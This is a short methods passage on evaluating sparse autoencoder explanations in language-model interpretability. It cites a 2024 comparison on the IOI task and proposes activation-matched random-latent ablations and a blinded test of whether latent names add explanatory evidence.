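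*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) compared SAEs with a dictionary built from labels for known variables in the indirect object identification (IOI) task, such as the two names and their order. The SAEs had interpretable latents for the task, but editing them controlled the model less well than editing the labelled dictionary. An explanation that claims both that a latent is interpretable and that editing it controls the model therefore needs evidence for each claim.

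Random latents are a fair comparison only if they are about as active as the selected ones, because strongly active latents tend to have larger effects whatever they represent. Nourbakhsh and colleagues came close to this by choosing their random latents from the active ones. A stricter comparison would pair each selected latent with a random one that has similar activation at the same tokens, then ablate both.

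The same pairs could test how people turn latent names into an explanation. A researcher could show people the names of the top-ranked latents and of their random partners, without saying which set is which, and ask which set better explains the output. If people chose the random set about half the time, the names would add nothing to the evidence from the ablations.
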